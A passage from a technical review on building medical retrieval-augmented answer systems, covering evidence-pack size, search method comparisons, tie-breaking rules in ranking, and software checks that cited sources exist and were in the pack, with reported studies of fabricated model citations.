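Adding more passages to a pack can make a model's answers worse. Nourbakhsh and colleagues tested several openly available models with 1 to 50 passages. On multiple-choice questions, Llama-3.1-8B did best with 5 passages, while Qwen2.5-7B and the much larger Llama-3.1-70B did best with 25 or more. Mistral-7B got steadily worse with more than 3. A developer who changes the language model should therefore test the cut-off again, even if the search is unchanged.

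To test the effect of irrelevant material, they also took 100 research questions for which a language model judged that every search method had found enough to answer correctly, then mixed in 20 unrelated documents. Llama-3.1-70B answered 66% correctly with BM25 passages alone, 26% with the unrelated documents added, and 41% with no documents. The test is harsh, since a working search would return documents that are at least on the topic, but it suggests that adding extra documents to a pack as a precaution can reduce accuracy.

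Several passages from one publication may repeat the same information, so avoiding repetition can also save space in the pack. Maximal marginal relevance does this by picking passages one at a time and marking down any that resemble those already chosen. In Bal and Puhan's test, it lowered the score for whether the pack held everything needed from 0.887 to 0.775, perhaps because similar passages can each hold a piece of the answer.

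### Which search method works best

No retrieval method is clearly best in recent comparisons. Bal and Puhan averaged four measures into one score and got 0.822 for vector search, 0.820 for combined keyword and vector search, and 0.827 for vector search with reranking. These differences are tiny, and the same small model, GPT-4o-mini, wrote and graded the answers. Searching with several rewordings of each question scored lower, at 0.772, because it retrieved more irrelevant passages.

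Nourbakhsh and colleagues ran a much larger comparison, with five models, ten sets of medical questions and four collections to search. They tried BM25, an older word-counting method called TF-IDF, MedCPT, and a fusion of BM25 and MedCPT. No method was consistently best, and MedCPT did not reliably beat plain word matching, despite its training on medical searches. They describe the differences as within one or two points for any pairing of model and collection, but some of their results differ by more. Llama-3.1-70B, searching Yahoo Answers, scored 85.77% with TF-IDF and 81.32% with MedCPT. The best method changes from one pairing to the next, so a developer cannot use these gaps to choose one in advance.

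Kim and colleagues came to a similar conclusion after trying BM25 and a newer vector model in place of MedCPT. Given 16 passages, Llama-3.1-8B correctly answered 61.0% of one set of exam questions with BM25, 66.0% with MedCPT and 65.4% with the newer vector model. On another set, the newer vector model scored highest. Each set had at most 500 questions, and the confidence intervals extend about four percentage points either way.

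A language model can also do the searching itself, by reading the question and choosing which sections to retrieve. *Verifiable by Construction* compares this approach with BM25 and vector search. Larger models from the same company tended to find the right section more often, though small ones were good enough for the task. Each model ran three times because the number of sections it chose varied between runs. A fair comparison has to account for this number, since a method that returns more sections is more likely to include the right one.

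Many of the tests in this field are small. With 25 questions, a success rate of 80% has a margin of error of about 16 percentage points, and with 199 it is still between five and six. *From PDF to Evidence* has 199 questions on 26 guidelines, an average of fewer than eight each. The questions were written from passages in the guidelines and reworded to avoid copying the text, and people reviewed 40 of them. Questions written this way always have an answer in the collection, whereas a doctor's question may not.

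### What experts found in the retrieved passages

Kim and colleagues studied what a typical medical search returns. They took 100 questions that real patients had asked online and 100 modelled on the US medical licensing exam. They used MedCPT to search PubMed, Wikipedia, textbooks, clinical guidelines and a medical reference work, and retrieved 16 passages for each question. GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B each answered every question with and without the passages, giving 800 answers. Eighteen people with medical training made 80,502 judgements about the passages, citations and answers.

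Each question came with a list of statements that a good answer must contain. People had drawn up the lists for the patients' questions from doctors' answers, and GPT-4o drew up those for the exam questions from experts' explanations. The reviewers called a passage relevant if it supported at least one of these statements, even partly. Only 22% of the passages were relevant (28% for the patients' questions and 15% for the exam questions). For 31% of the questions, none of the 16 passages was relevant. Together, the passages supported about a third of the required statements.

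This standard accepts partial support, but it counts a passage as irrelevant if the correct and useful fact it contains is not on the list. Even so, the result is poor for the most common search model in the 29 medical systems that Kim and colleagues surveyed. A pack containing only the top passage would have been worse, since that passage was irrelevant for 63% of the patients' questions and 82% of the exam questions.

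The models then did badly at picking out the useful passages. Of the retrieved passages that GPT-4o cited, 41% were relevant, and it cited 49% of the relevant passages available. For Llama-3.1-8B, the figures were 43% and 28%. Both models also cited sources that were not among the 16 retrieved passages. These made up 10% of GPT-4o's references and 38% of Llama's. The researchers looked for these sources online and could not confirm 13% of GPT-4o's and 77% of Llama's.

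Retrieval made the answers slightly worse. The share of answers free of factual errors fell 6 points from 68.0% for GPT-4o and 1 point from 39.5% for Llama. On the full set of exam questions from which the 100 came, accuracy fell from 71.1% to 70.5% for GPT-4o and from 49.4% to 45.8% for Llama. The size of GPT-4o's 6-point drop is uncertain, because it amounts to only 12 answers out of 200 and pairs of reviewers agreed only moderately about what was factually correct. Still, neither measure showed the improvement that people expect from retrieval.

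Some of the errors came from passages that were accurate but about something else. A patient asked for the safest single dose of Advil (ibuprofen), and GPT-4o answered 400 mg. Several of the retrieved studies had used 400 mg as the standard adult dose, but they were not about which dose was safest. In another case, a passage gave 25 ng/mL as the upper limit for the hormone prolactin, and GPT-4o called a patient's level of 28 abnormal. It had judged the level normal without the passage. The reviewers thought the limit did not apply to the question.

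GPT-4o's statements were nearly as accurate when they cited an irrelevant passage (95.2%) as when they cited a relevant one (97.1%). The model had often learned the fact in training and attached a passage that did not help to establish it. Counting only correct answers would not reveal these irrelevant citations, which a doctor would discover on opening them.

Kim and colleagues tried two remedies. They trained a copy of Llama-3.1-8B on the experts' judgements to filter out irrelevant passages, and they had the answering model write a provisional answer to use as the search query. With both, Llama's accuracy on one set of exam questions was 64.8%, up from 52.8% without retrieval. GPT-4o improved by 3.4 and 6.6 points on the two hardest sets but did not improve on the other three. These are the best results from six pack sizes, so a developer who has to pick one size in advance should expect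 somewhat smaller gains.

Both remedies could leave relevant evidence out of an evidence pack. The trained filter recognised about two thirds of the relevant passages, so it would discard the other third. Searching with a provisional answer is riskier. If that answer favours a drug, a warning may resemble the answer less than a recommendation does, and so rank lower. Exam accuracy would not reveal this bias. Searching with the original question as well and merging the lists would be safer.

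These were older models, and neither used a reranker. Newer models may be better at ignoring irrelevant passages, but they cannot cite a guideline that the search failed to find. The argument's first premise, that the pack holds the evidence that matters, therefore needs its own test on real questions from a hospital's doctors.

### Relevance, quality and policy

A passage can closely match the question and still come from a weak study, or from no study at all. Nourbakhsh and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-70B on medical exam questions, giving it passages from different collections. It scored 86.4% with no passages, 86.9% with PubMed abstracts, 86.5% with posts from Yahoo Answers, where anyone could reply, and 83.6% with medical textbooks. The model evidently knew most of the answers already, so the scores barely depended on the quality of the sources. Source quality still matters in practice,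 because a doctor could defend a decision by citing a PubMed abstract but hardly by citing a Yahoo Answers post.

Some systems therefore add quality to the ranking. *META-RAG* (2025) reorders medical articles by their reliability, by how far their findings differ, and by whether the results apply to the patient. *Med-R³* (2025), a method for training models to search and reason about medicine, has a language model sort each document into one of six levels of evidence. Meta-analyses and systematic reviews are at the top, followed by randomised trials, cohort studies, case-control studies, and case reports. Background information and expert opinion are at the bottom. (Whether the studies themselves are sound, and how many of them are independent, is a further question.)

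This order of levels is standard in medicine for judging whether a treatment works, but it is less suitable for finding harms. A rare side effect may first appear in case reports, and a ranking that puts trials first can push those reports out of a small pack. The FDA's metformin notice also doesn't clearly fit any of the levels. Because it is not a study, a model might well classify it as background information, although it is the regulator's official position and rests on several studies.

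Adding weights for date or jurisdiction raises the same difficulty. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the 2016 FDA notice scores 0.80 for relevance to the doctor's metformin question and the 2022 consensus scores 0.76. A bonus of 0.05 for documents less than five years old puts the consensus first, at 0.81. Another 0.05 for documents from the regulator in the patient's country puts the FDA notice first again, at 0.85, for an American patient but not for a Canadian. If only one document fits in the pack, these bonuses determine whether the doctor reads advice against starting metformin or a recommendation to start it at a lower dose.

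The size of the bonuses is a policy choice that a larger test set would not settle. Such a set could help find the weights that best reproduce its labellers' choices, but the labellers would already have decided whether a newer consensus should outrank an older official notice. DeepKnown's filter, which removes documents that are out of force before ranking the rest, is also a policy choice, equivalent to an unlimited penalty. It is easier to defend removing an expired subsidy rule than a medical guideline that is merely old.

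Omitting such weights is also a policy choice, because the system then ranks highest whichever text most resembles the question. In a hospital, the people who already decide which guidelines staff follow are better placed to set the weights than the search software's developer. The software should store the weights and the original relevance scores with each pack so that a reviewer can see which records would have been included without the weights.

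## Breaking ties between equally scored records

In the four-record example, records B and C tied because B ranked one place above C by keyword match and one place below it by vector similarity. The pack had room for only one of them, so the model would receive either B's recommendation or C's warning about kidney disease.

An ordinary program could break this tie without anyone noticing. Suppose it reads the word list first and stores the records in the order A, B, C, D. It then adds the scores from the vector list and sorts by the total. Many sorting routines keep tied items in their existing order, so B stays ahead of C and the model never receives the warning. If the program had read the vector list first, C would have come before B and taken the place, even with the same question, records and scores.

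### Where ties come from

Rank fusion produces ties easily because it uses only each record's position in each list. Two records that swap places between two lists always tie, even if their scores were close in one search and far apart in the other. Adding a reranker does not prevent this if fusion is the last step. *BIT.UA at BioASQ 14B* (2026), a paper on a biomedical question-answering system, uses the same formula to merge the results of several rerankers.

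Some systems ask a language model to grade each record on a short scale. If the model sorts 50 candidates into 11 grades, at least five must share a grade. *Likert or Not* (2025) reports that rankings improve as the grader gets more labels, up to about 11. A longer scale helps only if the model uses all of it. In *When Many Answers Are Valid, Voting Fails* (Vaidya, Jerzak and colleagues, 2026), a model with 12 billion parameters graded candidate solutions to reasoning problems and gave 78% of them the top score.

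Low-precision arithmetic creates ties between records whose true scores differ. To save time and memory, developers often run models in a 16-bit number format called BF16, which can represent values between 0.5 and 1 only in steps of 1/256. In *Reliable Evaluation Protocol for Low-Precision Retrieval*, Yang, Jang and colleagues (2025) report one question for which 19 passages share the score 0.99609375. When they calculated only the last step in a 32-bit format, no more than two of those passages still had the same score.

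Duplicate text also causes ties, since scoring that uses only the text gives identical passages identical scores. PRISMA's library holds five versions of the Novalgina insert, and a section that didn't change between versions would tie with its older copies. Unless the software removes old versions first, the tie-breaking rule determines which version the answer cites.

### Seven ways to break a tie

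| Rule | Repeatable? | Neutral? | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input order | Only if candidates always arrive in the same order | No, it favours whatever the software lists first | None |
| Internal index number | Only until someone rebuilds the index | No, it favours records indexed earlier | None |
| External identifier | Yes | No, the same record wins every time | Slower searches |
| Seeded hash | Yes, with the same seed and identifiers | Yes, over many ties | Very little |
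| Random draw, repeated | Only if the software stores the draws | Yes | A new pack and answer for each draw |
| Substantive key, such as date or evidence grade | Yes, if the dates and grades are fixed | No, by design | Reliable data and agreement on what to prefer |
| Admitting every tied record | Yes | Yes | A longer pack of unpredictable size |

### Input order and index numbers

Breaking ties by input order can make a ranking method look far better than it is. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Tie Handling Is Part of the Evaluation Protocol*, examined 30,000 tests of recommendations for beauty products on Amazon. Each test mixed the right product, one the customer had later reviewed, with 30 others, and the test files always listed the right product first. The method scored products on three yes-or-no attributes, such as whether they were fragrance-free, so every test contained ties.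 With ties left in input order, the method scored 0.85 on NDCG@10, which is 1 if the right product always ranks first and 0 if it never reaches the top ten.

Guo and colleagues then used a hash to break the ties and changed nothing else, and the score fell to 0.17. With another scoring method, which produced ties in only 0.39% of the tests, the score barely changed, from 0.1689 to 0.1685. They found the same pattern with films, where one method's score fell from 0.84 to 0.23.

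Yang and colleagues found a similar problem in document search. They compared the results of leaving tied documents in storage order with the average over all possible orders. For one reranker, storage order raised a measure of how early the first relevant document appeared from 69.37 to 78.45 out of 100. They think this happened because the relevant documents usually came earlier in the test data. On another measure, storage order put this reranker ahead of a rival by 75.04 to 74.48, but when they calculated the final scores at higher precision, the rival led by 74.34 to 73.35.

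A hospital's collection is unlikely to be in random order, even though it has no answer key to store first. If staff loaded the treatment guidelines before the safety notices, breaking ties by input order could rank recommendations above warnings.

Internal index numbers can also change. Lucene, an open-source search engine, numbers documents as it indexes them and by default breaks ties by that number. Lin and Yang (2019), in *The Impact of Score Ties on Repeatability in Document Ranking*, traced unstable rankings to this default. To save time, their software indexed several documents at once, so the numbering differed between runs. They built five indexes from each of several collections, and the same searches gave slightly different results from one index to another. Two hospitals with the same documents and software could therefore send the model different evidence packs, and so could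 one hospital after rebuilding its index.

### Identifiers and hashes

Lin and Yang recommend breaking ties by the document's identifier, which stays the same when someone rebuilds the index. In their tests this made searches 7% to 90% slower, because the software had to look up identifiers while searching. Simple searches of web pages slowed by about 20%, and the 90% was for a two-stage search of tweets, which are short and often tie. Looking up identifiers only for the few dozen candidates already retrieved should add much less time, though it would not settle ties for the last places in the candidate pool.

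*Foundation Agents Meet Agentic Deep Research* (2026) describes a system that forecasts the clinical codes in a patient's future record. The full system uses a reranker to make its final selection. A comparison version without the reranker sorts the codes by fused score and applies the identifier rule, breaking ties by the code itself.

Breaking ties by identifier gives a repeatable order, but not a neutral one. If a database numbers its records in order of publication, putting the lowest number first always favours the older record. In the example, alphabetical order always puts B ahead of C.

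A seeded hash removes this pattern. The software hashes a published number (the seed) together with identifiers for the question and the record, then sorts the tied records by the result. Anyone with the same inputs can repeat the calculation. The hash doesn't depend on what a record recommends, so over many questions B and C should each rank first in about half their ties, though the order for any one question is still arbitrary. Without the question's identifier, the same record would come first every time B and C tied.

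### Random draws and expected values

A random draw is as neutral as a hash, but nobody can reproduce it unless the software stores the result. A single draw is also noisy, so evaluators repeat the draws and report the average. A medical system could similarly build a pack for each draw and compare the answers. This would multiply the computation needed, but would show whether the way the tie is broken affects the advice.

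For evaluation, simple arithmetic can replace the draws. Suppose a records score higher than the tied group, the group has t records, and the pack has k places. If a is less than k, the chance that a particular tied record gets in is:

P = min(t, k − a) / t

In the example, one record ranks above two tied records, and the pack has two places. The kidney warning's chance of inclusion is min(2, 2 − 1) / 2, or 1/2. If a warning tied with 11 other records for the last three places, its chance would be 3/12, or 25%.

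Guo and colleagues work through the case in which all 31 products tie. The right product then has a 10/31 chance (32%) of reaching the top ten. To find the expected NDCG@10, they average over every place the product could take. Place r is worth 1 / log₂(r + 1) in the top ten and nothing below it:

(1/31) × [1/log₂ 2 + 1/log₂ 3 + … + 1/log₂ 11] = 0.147

A method that gives every product the same score therefore scores 0.147 on average, but it would score 1 if the file listed the right product first and ties stayed in input order. The beauty-product method's 0.17 is only slightly better than chance. Its exact average over all tie orders was 0.1693, and its average over 100 hash seeds was 0.1694.

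These averages are useful for judging a search method, but each doctor receives only one pack. A 50% chance of including the warning means about half the packs will lack it.

### Dates, grades and wider packs

A substantive key breaks ties by something that matters to the reader. Lin and Yang put the newest of the tied tweets first, and mention that organisers of a tweet-search evaluation had found this improved results. *DoAtlas-1* (2026) describes a clinical evidence system that compares tied records on a fixed list of secondary criteria and uses a unique identifier only if they are still equal. The system can then report which comparison separated the chosen record from the others.

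*Relevance Isn't All You Need* (2025) uses a language model to break ties, with an instruction to prefer documents that are more authoritative or have deeper reasoning. This is harder to repeat, because the model may judge these qualities differently on another run. The instruction also gives no order of priority for cases where the two qualities conflict.

The tie-breaking key can determine the advice. Suppose record B is a 2019 trial and record C is a 2023 case report. Putting the newest record first admits C's warning to the evidence pack, while putting the strongest evidence first admits B's recommendation. Choosing the key is a policy choice, like setting weights for date or jurisdiction, but the key applies only to ties and so cannot push a record below a less relevant one. Coarse scores produce many ties, so the key then decides much of the ranking.

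The last option is to admit every tied record. In the example, the pack would hold A, B and C, and the model would receive both the recommendation and the warning. *The Treatment of Ties in Rank-Biased Overlap* (Corsi and Urbano, 2024) describes a similar convention in sport, where two athletes who tie for second place both count as second.

Including every tied record can make a pack very long. If four records rank above a group of 12 tied ones, a pack meant for five records grows to 16. Nourbakhsh and colleagues found that extra passages can make some models less accurate. If the grader gives most candidates the top score, nearly the whole pool would get in. The software therefore needs an upper limit on pack size and another rule for tied groups that would exceed it. It also needs a rule for ordering tied records within the pack, since a passage's place in the prompt can affect the answer.

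### Reproducible does not mean sensible

If a tie-breaking rule is deterministic and its inputs are stable, an auditor can rebuild the pack and get the same records. This helps explain an answer, but it doesn't show that the pack included the right record. If the rule puts B ahead of C, every doctor who asks the question gets a pack without the warning, and each audit will confirm that the software worked as designed. With a random rule, about half the packs would include the warning, and someone might notice that the answers differed.

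Guo and colleagues recommend shuffling the candidates and checking that the ranking does not change. This tests repeatability well, but a rule that always favours B would pass.

In a medical system, the sensible first step is to calculate the final scores at higher precision, which Yang and colleagues found adds almost no time and removes most artificial ties. If the remaining tied group is small, the pack can include all of it. For larger groups, clinicians should choose the tie-breaking key, with an identifier as the last resort. The software should also record each tie at the cut-off and the records left out, because a reviewer who sees only the pack has no reason to suspect that they existed.

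### Whether ties are common and harmful

Whether ties are common enough to matter depends on how the software computes the scores. Corsi and Urbano looked at results that research groups submitted between 2009 and 2014 to TREC, a long-running evaluation of search systems. On average, 77% of the submissions contained ties, and 26% of the documents were tied, in groups averaging 12.5 documents. By contrast, Yang and colleagues tested a modern reranker at 32-bit precision and found an average of 9.99 different scores among the top ten passages. The average fell to 9.22 in the lower-precision BF16 format, where most passages still had a unique score.

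Ties also appear to have little effect on scores averaged over many searches. Lin and Yang found that rebuilding the index usually changed their measures only in the fourth decimal place, and at most in the third. On one collection of news articles, a BM25 search scored between 0.2498 and 0.2501 across five indexes. These averages cover the top 20, top 30 or top 1,000 results of each search. A tie at place 1,000 hardly affects such an average, but a tie for the last place in a three-record pack decides a third of the evidence.

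Vaidya and colleagues ran a harsher test on their program, which scores each of eight candidate solutions to a reasoning problem from 0 to 6 and picks the first one with the highest score. The top score was tied in 51% to 91% of cases, depending on which language model wrote the solutions. They recalculated accuracy by picking a wrong solution from every tied group that contained one. Accuracy fell by at most 0.6 percentage points for seven of the eight models, and from 38.4% to 34.1% for the eighth.

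In that test, it hardly mattered which of the tied solutions the program picked, because they were usually all correct or all incorrect. Equally relevant medical records are not interchangeable in this way. Records B and C score alike because they cover the same drug and the same patients, but they contain opposite advice.

No published study appears to measure how ties affect medical answers. Yang and colleagues say they did not measure the effect on any kind of RAG answer. A hospital could test this by finding which of its own questions produce a tie at the cut-off, building an evidence pack for each way of breaking the tie, and counting how often the advice changes.

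## Does the cited source exist, and was it in the pack?

Once the model has written its answer, software can check the citations in two ways that require no knowledge of medicine. An existence check looks up each identifier in a public register and passes it if it leads to a real publication. For biomedical papers the register is usually PubMed, which gives every paper a number called a PMID. A membership check passes an identifier only if it matches a record in the evidence pack.

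A citation can pass one check and fail the other. If the doctor's answer cites a study listed in the FDA's metformin notice instead of the notice itself, the identifier leads to a real paper, but the paper is not in the pack and the model never received it. A hospital's own guideline may be in the pack but have no public identifier. The second premise of the argument for relying on a cited answer requires only that the source was in the pack.

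### The membership test

If C is the set of identifiers that the answer cites and P is the set in the pack, the answer passes when C ⊆ P, meaning that everything in C is also in P. In practice, the software needs a few more steps:

1. Before the model answers, store a list of the pack's records with their labels, identifiers, versions and hashes.
2. Extract every citation from the answer, using the format that the prompt required.
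3. Convert each one to a standard form, for example by removing spaces and the prefix "PMID".
4. Look for an exact match in the stored list. Reject near matches, because a neighbouring number belongs to a different paper.
5. Recompute the hash of the matching record to confirm that its text has not changed.
6. If the citation points to a passage, confirm that the record contains that passage.
7. Search the rest of the answer for references in any other format, such as a web address or a surname followed by a year, and flag them.
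8. If a citation fails or the search flags something, return the answer to the model or send it to a person.

This check needs no language model and gives the same result every time. When a citation fails, the software should not delete it and keep the sentence, because the reader would then see an unsourced claim with no sign that its citation had failed.

An answer with no citations also passes, because it cites nothing outside the pack. Developers therefore also need to measure citation coverage, the share of claims that carry at least one citation.

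### What models cite without a pack

Ahmed, Dusanic and colleagues (2026), in *The Provenance Gap in Clinical AI*, tested what models cite when nobody gives them sources. They used 36 clinical scenarios about three pairs of nerve and muscle diseases that doctors can confuse, such as Duchenne and Becker muscular dystrophy. A specialist revised 22 of the scenarios. Four models were given no instructions about citations. Three models, including two of those four, were told to give a PMID for every clinical claim. Software then looked up each PMID in PubMed.

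| Model | Told to cite? | PMIDs given | Relevant paper | Paper in another field | No such paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | No | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4 | No | 0 | – | – | – |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | No | 0 | – | – | – |
| DeepSeek-v3 | No | 0 | – | – | – |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Yes | 577 | 88 (15.3%) | 455 (78.9%) | 34 (5.9%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Yes | 415 | 49 (11.8%) | 331 (79.8%) | 35 (8.4%) |
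| DeepSeek-v3 | Yes | 163 | 17 (10.4%) | 135 (82.8%) | 11 (6.7%) |

Ahmed and colleagues stress that the models without the instruction produced no relevant PMIDs, but this is mainly because they produced almost no PMIDs at all. Claude Sonnet 4.6 instead gave 89 references by author and year. Some may well be real papers, but they are slow to check. A PubMed search for one, "Wolfe et al., 2016", returns more than 600 results.

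With the instruction, the three models gave 1,155 PMIDs in total. Of these, 1,075 (93%) belonged to real papers, but only 154 (13%) belonged to relevant ones. These results are more worrying because an existence check would have passed nearly all of the PMIDs.

The software used a crude test of relevance, counting a paper as relevant if its title contained one of 30 terms for neuromuscular diseases. A paper on the side effects of long-term steroids in children could fail this test even if it supported a claim about treating Duchenne. A paper on the genetics of Duchenne would pass even if the model had cited it for a claim about steroids. The share of citations that supported their claims could therefore be higher or lower than 13%. Still, missed keywords are unlikely to explain most of the 921 papers that the software placed in other fields.

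### Audits of chatbots

In *Trust, truth and transparency*, an audit in the Annals of the Royal College of Surgeons of England, Sidhu, Selvamogan and Boddy (2026) tested nine chatbots that patients might use. On 20 August 2025 they asked each one six questions about surgery, such as the risks of gallbladder removal, first plainly and then with a request for references. Four of the nine gave references only when asked. In those answers, the rate of hallucinated references was 34% for Grok 3, 25% and 10% for two versions of DeepSeek, and 2% for ChatGPT-5. The other five chatbots had no hallucinated references.

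The Royal College of Surgeons of England's *More than a third of medical references generated by some AI platforms* (2026) publicised the audit, but its headline figure fits only Grok 3, which gave about 29 references. Sidhu and colleagues counted real but irrelevant references as hallucinated, so the share of invented ones may be lower. Nearly all of ChatGPT-5's references were real, but it scored lowest for source quality and cited Wikipedia 11 times in six answers.

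Nicholas Tiller and colleagues audited five chatbots in BMJ Open. According to BMJ Group's *Half of answers to evidence based questions “somewhat” or “highly” problematic*, they questioned the chatbots in February 2025 about subjects prone to misinformation, including vaccines and nutrition, and worded the questions to provoke bad advice. No chatbot produced a fully accurate reference list. The average completeness score was 40%, but an incomplete reference is not necessarily an invented one. The versions tested, listed in Hedrih (2026), *AI chatbots fail medical misinformation test, returning inaccurate and fabricated advice*, include Grok 2, from August 2024, and ChatGPT 3.5, from November 2022, so we can infer little from the audit about the chatbots of late 2026.

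Later tests still found invented references. In *Evaluating the Citation Accuracy of ChatGPT-5*, Bernstein, Bol and colleagues (2026) collected 2,736 references from ChatGPT-5 in February and March 2026 by asking it questions based on bone and joint surgery guidelines. They classed 7% as fabricated, a category that also included studies missing from PubMed. Only 49% of the references were correct in every detail, and only 8% of answers had no faulty references. The chatbot could search the web, but the researchers didn't record when it did. Only one medical student checked each answer, so some of the recorded errors may be the students' own mistakes.

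In *Hallucination Rate of Peer-Reviewed Citations Generated by Large Language Models*, Seifi and Seyfi (2026) tested three models with web search switched off. On 10 March 2026 they asked the models for ten recent references on each of ten topics in the intensive care of brain injury and disease, and told them not to fabricate any. The fabrication rate was 8% for DeepSeek-V3, 27% for GPT-5.3 and 50% for Grok-4. Grok-4 had produced no hallucinated references in the surgical audit seven months earlier. The two studies used different questions and definitions, but web search is the most likely reason for such a large gap. If so, access to sources affects the rate of invented references at least as much as the choice of model does.

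### Invented cases in court

Courts have been dealing with the same failure since 2023. In Mata v. Avianca, a personal injury case in New York, two lawyers filed a brief that cited six non-existent decisions generated by ChatGPT. One of them had asked ChatGPT whether a case was real, and the answer was yes. The judge imposed a $5,000 fine.

In June 2025, the High Court in London ruled on two similar cases together. In one, a claim against Qatar National Bank, 18 of the 45 authorities cited by the claimant's side did not exist. Many of the others did not contain the words quoted from them or did not support the argument. The judges warned lawyers that citing fictitious cases could lead to contempt of court proceedings. Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher, keeps a public list of decisions about material invented by AI, which had several hundred entries by the end of 2025.

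A search of a legal database would have caught the 18 nonexistent cases in minutes, but the others would have passed because they were real.

### Why a real identifier is weak evidence

PubMed assigns PMIDs roughly in order. It holds more than 35 million references, and recent PMIDs are around 41 million, so a number picked at random below 41 million would belong to a real paper more than four times in five. Random guessing would therefore have done nearly as well as the 93% in Ahmed and colleagues' test.

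A better existence check also compares the title, authors and year in the reference with those in the register. Bernstein and colleagues found that 37% of ChatGPT-5's references had a wrong or missing PMID and 31% had a wrong title. Some PMIDs were off by a single digit, and some belonged to another article in the same journal. Some titles were cut short, while others combined the titles of two similar papers. It is therefore difficult to decide how strict the comparison should be, because an exact one would reject a real paper cited with a shortened title, and a loose one might accept a blend of two papers.

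An evidence pack avoids this difficulty because the model only has to write a label, and the software can then fill in the title, authors and PMID from the stored record.

Asking a second language model to judge an answer is no substitute for looking up its references. Ahmed and colleagues asked three older models to rate how verifiable answers were on a scale from 1 to 5. Answers written without any sources scored 4.34, and answers from the researchers' own system, which supplies the model with real PMIDs, scored 4.59. When the judges also received the results of a PubMed lookup, the score for answers written without sources fell to 1.38, while the score for the researchers' system rose slightly to 4.65. The fall is unsurprising, because the lookup results identified the citations that had failed. The first round is more informative because it shows that the judges could not tell the two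 kinds of answer apart by reading them.

Even a perfect lookup would catch only some citation errors. Pan, Jian and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Benchmarking Gaps in Large Language Models for Health and Medicine*, count incorrect citations as a form of medical hallucination, alongside false facts and faulty reasoning. They found hallucinations in more than 74% of tests across 15 models, but that figure combines all the forms, so it doesn't show how often citations were wrong. The table sorts citation errors into five kinds, with examples from the metformin question.

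| Error | Example | Existence check | Membership check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated source | A trial that nobody ran | Catches it, unless the invented number belongs to a real paper | Catches it |
| Wrong identifier | The FDA's advice with the label of the ACP summary | Misses it | Misses it if the wrong label is also in the pack |
| Irrelevant source | A paper on metformin in people with healthy kidneys | Misses it | Misses it if the search put the paper in the pack |
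| Misrepresented source | "The FDA recommends starting metformin at an eGFR of 38 (A)" | Misses it | Misses it |
| Vague source | "According to international guidelines" | Has nothing to look up | Has nothing to compare |

### Does a closed pack remove the problem?

A closed pack stops fabricated sources from reaching the reader only if the software rejects citations to sources outside the pack. Both models in Kim and colleagues' study were given passages but also cited other sources. A membership check would have rejected all of those citations.

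Ahmed and colleagues' system, HEG-TKG, stores facts from the medical literature as a network, with each fact linked to the PMID of the paper it came from. GPT-4.1 receives the relevant facts and writes the answer. All 203 PMIDs in its answers were real and belonged to the right field. This was almost guaranteed, because Ahmed and colleagues built the network from searches for the diseases in question.

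They then compared each of 200 claims with the abstract of the paper it cited. GPT-4.1, which had also written the answers, classified 53% of the claims as directly established by the abstract. Most of the rest were on the right topic, but the abstract did not state them. Two claims contradicted their sources, though both citations would pass a membership check. One was about Guillain-Barré syndrome and cited a review of a different nerve disease. The other gave a figure of 6% where the paper reported 4.2%.

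Only 37% of the claims in HEG-TKG's answers carried a PMID. The model can also draw on its memory, so readers can't necessarily trace the rest to the evidence it received. Ahmed and colleagues argue that they can, because the system stores all of that evidence. But when the researchers planted 15 false statements in it, the model still gave the correct answer in 12 cases, so those answers cannot have come from the planted statements.

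They also conclude that traceable citations require a network of facts and not just access to documents. Their comparison system received passages from many of the same sources and produced no verifiable citations. But those passages came without PMIDs or other citation details, so the model had nothing to cite. Numbering the passages, as DealsFlow does with its web pages, might have been enough to make citations traceable.

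In an earlier test of the same claim, Stanford University researchers led by Varun Magesh put more than 200 legal research questions to commercial tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters in 2024. The tools retrieve material from the companies' own legal collections, and LexisNexis had advertised linked citations free of hallucinations. The researchers counted an answer as hallucinated if it got the law wrong or cited a source that did not support it, and found rates between 17% and 33%. The products have changed since then, so these rates describe only the 2024 versions. One answer applied a test for abortion laws from a Supreme Court decision that the court had overruled in 2022. A citation to that decision would still pass both checks, because the decision was real and in the collection.

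### Four hard cases

A citation can name the right record even when the claim comes from the wrong passage in it. If an answer gives a metformin dose and cites record C, the full KDIGO guideline, the check passes whether the dose comes from the dosing figure or from a section about another drug. If each passage has its own label, the software can reject a citation to a passage the model never received, but the model can still cite the wrong passage among those it did receive.

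Suppose the answer states the FDA's advice correctly but cites record B, from the ACP, instead of record A, from the FDA. With labels such as A, B and C or 1, 2 and 3, most copying errors produce the label of another record in the pack, so the citation passes the check. If the labels were PMIDs, a one-digit error would almost certainly give a number outside the pack, and the check would catch it. Short random labels such as K7F and R2M would work too, and the software could replace them with ordinary numbers before the doctor sees the answer. Changing the labels only helps catch copying errors. If the model picks the wrong record and copies its label correctly, the software has to detect that the sentence names the FDA while the cited record comes from the ACP.

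**An answer can name a study without citing it.** A sentence such as "a large trial at Yale found no increase in lactic acidosis" has no label, so the software extracts nothing and the check passes. A search for PMIDs likewise missed 89 references that Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave by author and year. Scanning for surnames and years would have found those references but not the Yale sentence. A second language model could list every study the answer mentions, and a person could compare the list with the pack. Some studies missing from the pack will be harmless, because a record in the pack discusses them.

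**The pack may contain only a summary of a source.** The sample answer to the doctor cites record B for the 2022 consensus, but B is only the ACP's summary, and the consensus statement itself is not in the pack. The citation passes, although neither the model nor a reader who opens B has seen the original. If the summary left out a condition, the answer will leave it out too. The answer should include the words "according to the ACP's summary", or the software should add the original before freezing the pack. If the model cites the consensus statement directly, the citation will pass the existence check and fail the membership check. The rejection is correct even if every word of the claim is true, because the model had only the summary.

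## Does the cited passage support the whole claim?

A citation can point to the right record and still be inadequate, because the cited passage may establish only part of the claim. The argument's third premise requires support, meaning that the passage establishes every part of the claim.

A cited passage can be relevant to a claim without supporting all of it. For example, an answer might say "The FDA advises against starting metformin at this eGFR, and the highest dose is 1,000 mg a day" and cite the sentence in record A that advises against starting the drug. That sentence is about the right drug and the right patients, but it gives no dose, so it supports only the first half of the claim.

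A support check also doesn't determine whether a claim is true. The dose is in record B, so the claim may well be correct even though the cited sentence does not establish it. An outdated guideline can fully support advice that doctors have since abandoned. *When fluency outpaces provenance*, an article on health misinformation, separates the question a support check answers, whether a source supports the specific claim, from whether the source exists and whether it is adequate for what the reader intends to do.

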